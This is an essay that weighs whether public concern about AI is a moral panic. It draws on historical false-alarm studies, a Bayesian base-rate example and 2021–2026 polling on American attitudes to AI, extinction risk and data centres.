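Even the coffee example is not a clear false alarm, because rulers had some reason to fear coffee houses as places to plot. Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675 because he thought people spread sedition there. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the Bastille fell.

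It is often hard to decide whether an old fear "proved wrong". In 1906 a St Louis newspaper included "chauffeur's wrist" among the ailments it blamed on new inventions. Pessimists Archive reprints the article as an example of hypochondria, but cranking an early car really could break the driver's wrist, and doctors still call the injury a chauffeur's fracture. In 2019 a forecaster predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. CSIS counts this prediction as a failure because COVID-19 killed seven million in three years. That is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported, but the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in the first two years. The forecaster was too pessimistic, but a pandemic did arrive within months, so this is an odd case to cite against listening to warnings.

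Other fears fade because people act on them. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and few computers failed when 2000 began. Countries that had done much less also had little trouble, so nobody knows how much the repairs prevented.

Political failure also doesn't show that a fear was wrong. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* opens with the Doge of Venice ignoring Filippo de Strata's plea against printing. The backlash against AI may well fail too, but the people who rightly asked Washington to jam the Rwandan radio station RTLM also failed.

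### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published the most thorough check on lists of false alarms. Its first report on early warnings, in 2001, had the opposite bias from Pessimists Archive because it covered only hazards that authorities had neglected. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the next report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

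They agree that an alarm was false only if a regulator acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", which they define as 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
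| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms is too low in the everyday sense of the term. They leave out the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which frightened many parents, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That is reasonable for a study of over-regulation, but a sceptic about AI is talking about fear. They also don't count a case as a false alarm if the evidence is unclear, which can only lower the count.

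Even if all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 unregulated ones were false alarms, the 28 real risks would still make up almost a third of the list. That is a lot for a list drawn mostly from a few books written to expose needless scares.

The 28 are also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real by treating statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria would hide any false alarms. Cox seems to be right about at least some of the 28, since one of them is the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers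 generally safe.

The study also cannot show what share of all alarms come true, because the critics' books left out both warnings that everyone soon accepted and scares that everyone soon forgot. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, but they are comparing two collections assembled in different ways and for different reasons.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. He took 31 controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977, and judged a generation later whether each warning had been valid. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article from Resources for the Future, which published Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Lawless chose the cases because they were controversial, before many of them were settled, which removes much of the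 bias. But the sample is small and old, and it covers only health risks.

Mazur also found that the true warnings had more often reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution, and less often from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were more often true than those that appeared amid other scares. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true. If that holds more widely, a newspaper frenzy, which sociologists treat as part of a moral panic, is no sign that the danger is imaginary. These patterns have exceptions, and Mazur pointed out that Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned of the harm done by the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist and citizen.

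### Predictions of the end of the world

Health hazards are a poor comparison for catastrophic AI risk. There is little sign that anyone expected trains or electricity to end the world, though sceptics sometimes say people did. Victorian doctors speculated, wrongly, that the shaking and speed of railway travel might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers sensibly demanded that companies bury their overhead wires after a current killed a lineman, John Feeks, in front of a crowd in 1889.

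Ben Landau-Taylor thinks fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, but in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) he finds no popular belief that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. This weakens the idea that people have always expected new inventions to destroy civilisation.

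Landau-Taylor's own argument covers the century since then, in which people have expected civilisation to end because of bombing, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. He thinks there is more demand for such stories than there are real apocalypses. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then describe how it might happen within a decade or two, on much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

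This is a good reason to distrust the popularity of a prophecy and to ask where its dates come from, but a weaker reason to expect any given prophecy to fail. Landau-Taylor says people should judge each one on its technical merits. There have only been about half a dozen, and several overlap. Some partly came true. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers did burn cities. Pollution became less dangerous partly because, as Landau-Taylor himself reports, rich countries made industry clean up in the 1970s.

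A list of past predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it. Every extinction prediction on the list will have failed, however high the risk was. The fact that the world has not ended is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, although history can still provide some evidence because near misses would leave traces.

The closest precedent may be the fear in the early 2000s that tiny self-copying machines would get out of control and consume everything. That fear faded because nobody could build the machines. Some of the AI systems that worry people already exist, although the most extreme fears are about systems more capable than today's.

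### How much the choice of cases matters

A worked example shows how much depends on the comparison. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

Suppose that 10 per cent of comparable past alarms were right. That is one right for every nine wrong, or odds of 1 to 9. Now suppose that the present evidence is five times likelier to turn up when an alarm is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, says to multiply the odds by that factor:

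odds after the evidence = odds before × 5 = 5 to 9

The probability is then 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or about 36 per cent. Other starting shares give very different answers:

| Share of comparable alarms that were right | If the evidence is twice as likely when an alarm is right | If it is five times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% |
| 58% (Mazur's 18 of 31) | 73% | 87% |

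Two people can agree that the present evidence raises fivefold the odds that the alarm is justified, yet end up at 17 and 68 per cent because one started at 4 per cent and the other at 30. The answer therefore depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases each person has in mind. Someone who compares AI with comic books will start lower than someone who compares it with industrial chemicals.

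There is no formula for choosing which class of past alarms to compare with the alarm about AI. A fair class would include every alarm of the relevant kind, and its compiler would set the rules for inclusion before looking at how the cases turned out. It would also have to suit the particular fear, because AI resembles a new medium when it writes news articles and a weapon when it helps someone attack a power station. A single base rate for "the alarm about AI" would mix these different fears together.

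The factor of five needs as much care. Based on Mazur's findings, heavy press coverage would warrant a factor of about one, which leaves the odds unchanged. Measured harm would warrant a larger factor. If the reference class already includes only alarms that scientists raised, increasing the odds because scientists are raising this one counts the same fact twice.

### A small chance of a large loss

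Even a sceptic who ends up at 17 per cent has not shown that the concern is excessive. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and people in their path still do well to take shelter, because an hour in the cellar costs little and a tornado can kill them. A precaution is worth its price when

chance of harm × size of the loss × share of the risk it removes > cost of the precaution

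If there is a 17 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, a measure that halves that chance is worth up to $8.5 billion, even though the loss would probably not happen without the measure either.

One of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms also suggests that a fear that proves false may have been proportionate when people held it. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected a group of soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and what was at stake.

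The response is easier to criticise than the fear. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the programme went ahead and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, turned out to be several times more common among the vaccinated, and the authorities stopped the campaign in December. A large possible loss can justify concern, research and preparation without justifying every measure proposed to prevent it.

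The calculation also doesn't work if people can choose any numbers they like. A large enough imagined loss would justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster, so the probability has to be based on some evidence. And the calculation is useful only for fears about very large losses. A 17 per cent chance that students will stop writing their own essays may be too low to justify much alarm.

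## Who is worried about AI, and about what?

About half of American adults say that AI makes them more concerned than excited. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked them nearly the same question since 2021. The current wording, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each age group who were more concerned:

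| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

For the 2026 figures Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

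Nearly all of the overall rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 well-known AI researchers warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. The surveys can't separate the effects of these two events. Overall concern has hardly changed since, mainly because a rise among younger people offset a fall among older people. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

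Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent thought so in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Gallup's total fell and then rose again while Pew's stayed flat, but both pollsters found young people turning against AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

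Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Across all 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, and in South Korea only 16 per cent were.

For earlier decades, newspapers are a rough substitute for polls. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph for optimism and to mark specific hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and coverage in this major American gatekeeper was still mostly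 hopeful in 2016. The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of humans losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. That increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a single worker's vote was enough to count a mention. When the researchers checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. The study also measures what editors printed, which may differ from what readers thought.

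### Which groups worry most

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026. They asked who used chatbots and what effect people expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years. All figures are percentages:

| Group | Uses chatbots | Expects a negative effect | Expects a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49 | 40 | 16 |
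| Aged 18–29 | 66 | 48 | 14 |
| Aged 65 and over | 23 | 35 | 15 |
| Lower income | 41 | 40 | 14 |
| Upper income | 66 | 33 | 23 |
| Republicans | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Democrats | 50 | 43 | 14 |
| Men | 50 | 36 | 22 |
| Women | 47 | 43 | 11 |

Most of the rest expected equal amounts of good and bad or were unsure. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain much of the worry. Young adults and people with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate, but young adults are the most pessimistic group in the table and people with high incomes are the least pessimistic. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect harm (39 per cent) as people who had heard a little (41 per cent). The few who had heard nothing were mostly unsure.

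The income gap is wider when people consider AI's effect on themselves. Among upper-income adults, 34 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on them personally and 24 per cent expected a bad one. Among lower-income adults, 17 per cent expected a good effect and 32 per cent a bad one. Fox News found a similar pattern among voters in April 2026, when 54 per cent of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters.

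Education also seems to make people more open to AI. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults for Pew in June 2025. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85 per cent thought AI should have some role in developing medicines, compared with 52 per cent of those with a high school education or less. But every demographic group was much more likely to be concerned than excited, so education affects how strongly people worry more than it affects whether they worry.

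Republicans and Democrats are now about equally concerned about AI. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but by June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The parties differ more in their confidence in the government to regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74 per cent, among Democrats. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one in that period, so these answers probably reflect views of the president as much as views of AI.

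### Jobs, skills and information

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 per cent thought it would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. When Gallup asked about the next 10 years, 79 per cent expected fewer jobs.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but that workers didn't expect to lose their own jobs. That may be changing among young people. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of 18- to 34-year-olds said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios adds that research suggests fewer losses. The answers could still all be honest, because dozens of people may know the same dismissed worker.

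When people explain their worries about AI in their own words, they most often mention its effect on human abilities and relationships, not jobs. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high, and asked them why. Of that group, 27 per cent said AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. One teacher feared that children would stop developing curiosity and the ability to solve problems. Another 18 per cent mentioned damage to accurate information, 17 per cent raised concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

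Most people therefore say they worry about AI's effect on information when pollsters mention it, but few put it first when they answer without a prompt. In August 2024 Pew gave people a list of possible problems, and 66 per cent said they were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 56 per cent for job losses. The 18 per cent who raised information without a prompt were a share of the 57 per cent who saw high risks, so they make up only about one adult in ten.

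People are partly afraid of being fooled. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 per cent of adults thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could. Some of the respondents who mentioned information feared deliberate falsehoods, and one man wrote that AI could produce misinformation much faster than people can.

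### Data centres

AI companies need data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, and many people don't want one nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. It found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Opposition was higher among Democrats (57 per cent) than among Republicans (38 per cent), but more Republicans opposed than supported them.

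Much of the concern is about water, electricity and the landscape. In an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about 60 per cent of people supported limits on new data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. About two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The share of Democrats was up from about half in 2025. People can oppose a data centre for the same reasons they would oppose a steelworks, without fearing AI.

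### Will AI destroy humanity?

In the same month Politico, a news organisation, published a poll that journalists widely summarised as 63 per cent of Americans saying AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online for the poll on 13–15 September. Of these, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The headline figure combines all three groups. Without the "moderate" answers it would be 37 per cent, and nobody knows what probability respondents meant by "moderate".

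Just before the poll, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on American companies to slow down together. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, connects the result to these warnings. He also reports that only 26 per cent of people thought AI executives were issuing them as a marketing stunt. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's.

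Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, reports an even higher figure, with 73 per cent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, although only 38 per cent were very concerned. When they had to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, so many people seem to associate catastrophic AI risk with deliberate human misuse.

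The September warnings didn't make people gloomier about AI's effect on everyday life. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a larger change before then, with the figure rising 11 points from April 2025 to 55 per cent in March.

Few voters treat extinction as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI. They may think extinction is a long way off or that no politician could prevent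 it. Some probably answered a strange question quickly and would not stand by their answer.

Fear is also less common when people choose their own words. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, the share of voters who said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous fell from 16 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2026. The share expressing caution or distrust rose from 8 to 12 per cent.

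### The wording of the question

Three polls in the first seven months of 2026 produced very different results on whether American voters like AI. NBC News found that 26 per cent had a positive view and 46 per cent a negative one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fox News found 43 per cent favourable and 54 per cent unfavourable. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that the polling firm HarrisX found 56 per cent favourable and 36 per cent unfavourable in July. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in five months, since Pew and Gallup found no such improvement. More than a quarter of voters in NBC's poll were neither positive nor negative, compared with 3 per cent in Fox's, so part of the gap depends on how easily people could stay neutral.

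The share of people who say AI does more harm than good also varies with whether a poll reports a middle answer. Gallup offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent choose, while 39 per cent see more harm. Quinnipiac reports no middle answer, and 53 per cent of its respondents see more harm.

Answers about policy depend just as much on how the question is asked. Politico's poll found 48 per cent in favour of pausing AI development and 31 per cent in favour of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four choices later that month, 47 per cent wanted to slow down and 30 per cent wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing down to stopping.

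Whether more people expect AI to help or to harm can even depend on which use of AI the question is about. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 per cent agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse.

The polls still have some use despite these problems, because different pollsters get similar answers to similar questions. In early 2026 Annenberg found that 17 per cent of people expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 42 per cent a negative one. Pew's figures for society were 16 and 40 per cent. About two-thirds of Pew's respondents said in February that AI was advancing too fast, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 per cent from an October poll.

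### Experts and other elites

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. They found the experts by listing people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences.

| Percentage who | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
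| Expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Are highly concerned about less human connection | 57 | 37 |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55 | 57 |

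The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but just as worried about its effect on information. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections, and few expected it to be good for news. The public's worry about false information is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology.

The experts' optimism about jobs and AI's overall benefits is weaker evidence, because many of them earn their living from AI and 76 per cent expected to benefit from it personally. Experts at companies were also more trusting, with 39 per cent having little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60 per cent of those at universities. The answers are now two years old and represent only the experts who replied.

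AI researchers are also the wrong elite for testing whether the concern comes from gatekeepers, because most of them never decided what the public could read, and AI has raised their standing. Journalists are a better test. In late 2024 the Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveyed about 1,000 British journalists. It found that 62 per cent saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, while 15 per cent saw it as a large or very large opportunity. But a threat to journalism is not the same as a threat to society, so these answers can't show whether journalists worry more than their readers do. Comparable figures for officials and business leaders are hard to find. McClain and colleagues had too few experts in government to report their views separately.

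The heads of several AI companies have warned about AI themselves, but 74 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently believe the warnings even though they don't trust these leaders.

### What people do

Some opponents of AI have protested or attacked property. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists protests in India, Britain and France, and cases of American students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. Activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction.

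These actions show that some people feel strongly, but not how many. Their target is also often unclear. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protesters' posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras, or figures for chatbots' water use. The halts are better evidence of broad opposition because elected officials usually need public support to impose them. However, they concern buildings, and governments imposed them partly to protect electricity and water supplies.

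Meanwhile, more people are using AI. Pew found that 33 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49 per cent used one in 2026, although it changed the question slightly. Six in ten now read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 13 per cent get news from chatbots.

Some of these users must be worried about AI. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 73 per cent were willing to let it help them at least a little with daily tasks. Those figures add up to 123 per cent, so at least 23 per cent of adults were in both groups. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 per cent of adults under 30 use chatbots and expect AI to harm society.

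Their concern may still be sincere. A student may think chatbots make people lazy and still use one because everyone else in the class does. People may also avoid AI for reasons other than fear. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60 per cent told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer said the same of privacy or accuracy.

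## Does concern about AI fit the definition of a moral panic?

Marc Andreessen thinks concern about AI is a moral panic. In a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, he wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI had set off a "full-blown" one. He accepts that new technologies have often done harm and that a panic may start from a legitimate worry, but he argues that the panic then inflates the worry until people can no longer deal with the real problems. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial stake in how governments respond.

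### The argument that it is a panic

Grady and Castro (2023) give a more detailed version of Andreessen's pattern in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Their "tech panic cycle" has four stages. At first, only inventors and specialists know the new tool, and fear is low. Then campaigners, politicians, journalists and threatened industries spread alarm until it reaches a "height of hysteria". In the third stage, the public starts using the tool, likes it and stops listening to the alarm. Finally, the alarmists move on to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and advised governments to put off any rules aimed at it until the hysteria had passed.

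Recorded music is one of Grady and Castro's examples. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that machines would end singing as an accomplishment. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records and lifted the ban only in return for royalties. Grady and Castro conclude that the fear for musicians' jobs was unfounded because live music survived. But thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when cinemas installed sound, and the union won its royalties because records were earning money that players did not share.

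The cycle is also hard to test. Grady and Castro date the height of hysteria over books to between 1863 and 1897, some four centuries after Gutenberg. If a panic can take that long to peak, nobody alive today could show that the cycle was wrong about AI. The cycle also predicts that familiarity calms the public, which people can check sooner. So far this has not happened. Chatbot use among American adults has grown since 2024, but Pew's measure of concern has stayed about the same, and young adults, who are among the heaviest users, have become more worried.

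Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, focus on how people talk about AI. They list signs of a technopanic, such as quasi-religious language about godlike machines, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks. Their examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute that studies AI risk. He proposed an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the ban. Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against computers in the *Dune* novels. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that panic was necessary because people would not otherwise act.

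The press also became more alarmed. In 2022 its stories about AI were mostly about copyright and students cheating. In February 2023 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a reporter's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and by June *Time* had a cover about the end of humanity.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that calling the reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless. They also chose the most extreme examples they could find, so the examples aren't evidence of how common such language is. Nobody can judge Yudkowsky's proposal without first judging the risk from AI. He believed that extinction was close to certain without a ban. Accepting some risk of war to prevent it would be proportionate if he was right, but appalling if he was wrong.

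By 2026 newspaper columnists were calling the backlash against data centres a moral panic. Jonah Goldberg, in the L.A. Times' *The freak-out over AI data centers is creating a moral panic*, compares it with the 1980s alarm over the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which some Christian groups said opened children to demons. He quotes a commentator on Steve Bannon's programme who described data centres as neurons of the Antichrist. Goldberg concedes that the buildings use a lot of water, can raise electricity bills and are ugly. His main evidence of irrationality is a poll in which more people would accept a nuclear power station or a steel factory nearby than a data centre, a preference he calls "bonkers". But it may be quite sensible, because a nuclear plant permanently employs hundreds of people, most data centres employ far fewer, and American nuclear power has a good safety record.

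Goldberg also thinks that people in a moral panic cannot recognise it until it is over. That would make the accusation of panic impossible to rebut, because he would expect someone who was panicking to deny it.

Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, likens the alarm about AI to the Salem witch trials. He argues that it arose suddenly by comparing Politico's September poll about the destruction of humanity with a December 2025 poll that found opinion evenly split on data centres. Because the polls asked about different things, the comparison can't show whether fear of extinction had grown.

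### Baptists, bootleggers and cults

Andreessen also thinks the alarm is spread by two groups, which he calls "Baptists" and "bootleggers." Economists use the phrase for sincere campaigners and self-interested parties who support the same regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the a16z essay, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are companies that want rules to keep competitors out, along with researchers and activists whose salaries depend on the fear. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

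The Baptists-and-bootleggers argument is a useful warning about regulation, since large AI companies do have an interest in rules that small ones can't afford to follow. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen himself says that Baptists are sometimes right and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. The salary test also counts too many people as bootleggers, because nearly every expert on any hazard is paid for their work, including the engineers who inspect bridges. Some opponents of regulation have a financial interest too, such as investors who would earn more without it.

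Andreessen also compares people who fear AI to apocalyptic cults. Millenarian movements expect an event that will transform the world and believe a devoted few will bring it about or survive it. He argues that people who fear AI fit each part of this description because they expect a catastrophe, think only drastic measures can prevent it, and see themselves as the ones who understood.

Groups worried about AI bear some resemblance to doomsday cults, and a close community with a frightening belief may well reinforce its own errors. But a correct warning of a disaster would look much the same. Volcanologists who order an evacuation also predict destruction, demand drastic action and claim to know more than their neighbours. A better test of a cult is how its members treat evidence that the end is not near. Some of the organisations most worried about AI have published findings that the danger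 from present models is low.

### The five criteria

Concern about AI easily meets the first of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, that people worry more than they used to. Pew's measure of concern jumped in 2023, and politicians in both parties now campaign on the issue. A justified response to a new danger would meet this criterion equally well.

Hostility is harder to assess because it isn't clear who the folk devil is. Most people distrust the leaders of AI companies, and a few activists have attacked buildings. But Cohen's folk devils were teenagers with little power to answer the newspapers, whereas the chief executives of AI companies are among the richest and most influential people in the world and can easily respond in public.

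Ordinary people accused of using AI fit the role better. Luccioni and LaCroix describe self-appointed detectives who search books for signs of machine writing, and authors who have lost contracts, prizes and jobs on suspicion of using it. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite writers, and on new authors who don't yet have a recognisable style. Software that claims to detect AI text is biased against people writing in a second language. Universities urge students to learn to use AI and then punish them for using it in coursework. These accusations come close to the stereotyping Cohen described, although they are a small part of public concern about AI.

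There is only a loose consensus about AI. Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried, and Hammer notes that Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, a right-wing populist, spoke at the same anti-AI event in September. But Goode and Ben-Yehuda also required people to agree about what the threat is and who is responsible for it. One opponent of AI may fear for the local water supply while another fears killer machines. President Donald Trump has called the alarm a hoax, and most AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. The definition also allows for consensus within a particular part of society, and some groups, such as working artists, come closer to it. In a 2026 study that Luccioni and LaCroix cite, 99 per cent of the visual artists polled disliked AI.

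Concern about AI partly meets the criterion of volatility. It rose suddenly in the first half of 2023 but has not died down in more than three years. A more typical eruption came in September 2026, when a single resignation post drew over 115 million views and members of Congress rushed to respond. Even then, Quinnipiac found that Americans' expectations about AI in their daily lives hardly moved. The alarm may still fade, but Orben's account of earlier technologies suggests that this would be weak evidence that the alarm had been mistaken.

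The remaining criterion is disproportion, which is essential to the concept of a moral panic. No single answer covers every fear about AI, because some have more evidence behind them than others.

Some of the claims about data centres are false or far-fetched, but the opposition doesn't rest only on those. Luccioni and LaCroix describe operators who can't wait for a grid connection and install gas-fired generators on site instead. The company xAI did this at its Colossus 1 data centre, and the pollution led to protests and legal action. A town that refuses a large industrial building over noise, power or air quality isn't obviously overreacting.

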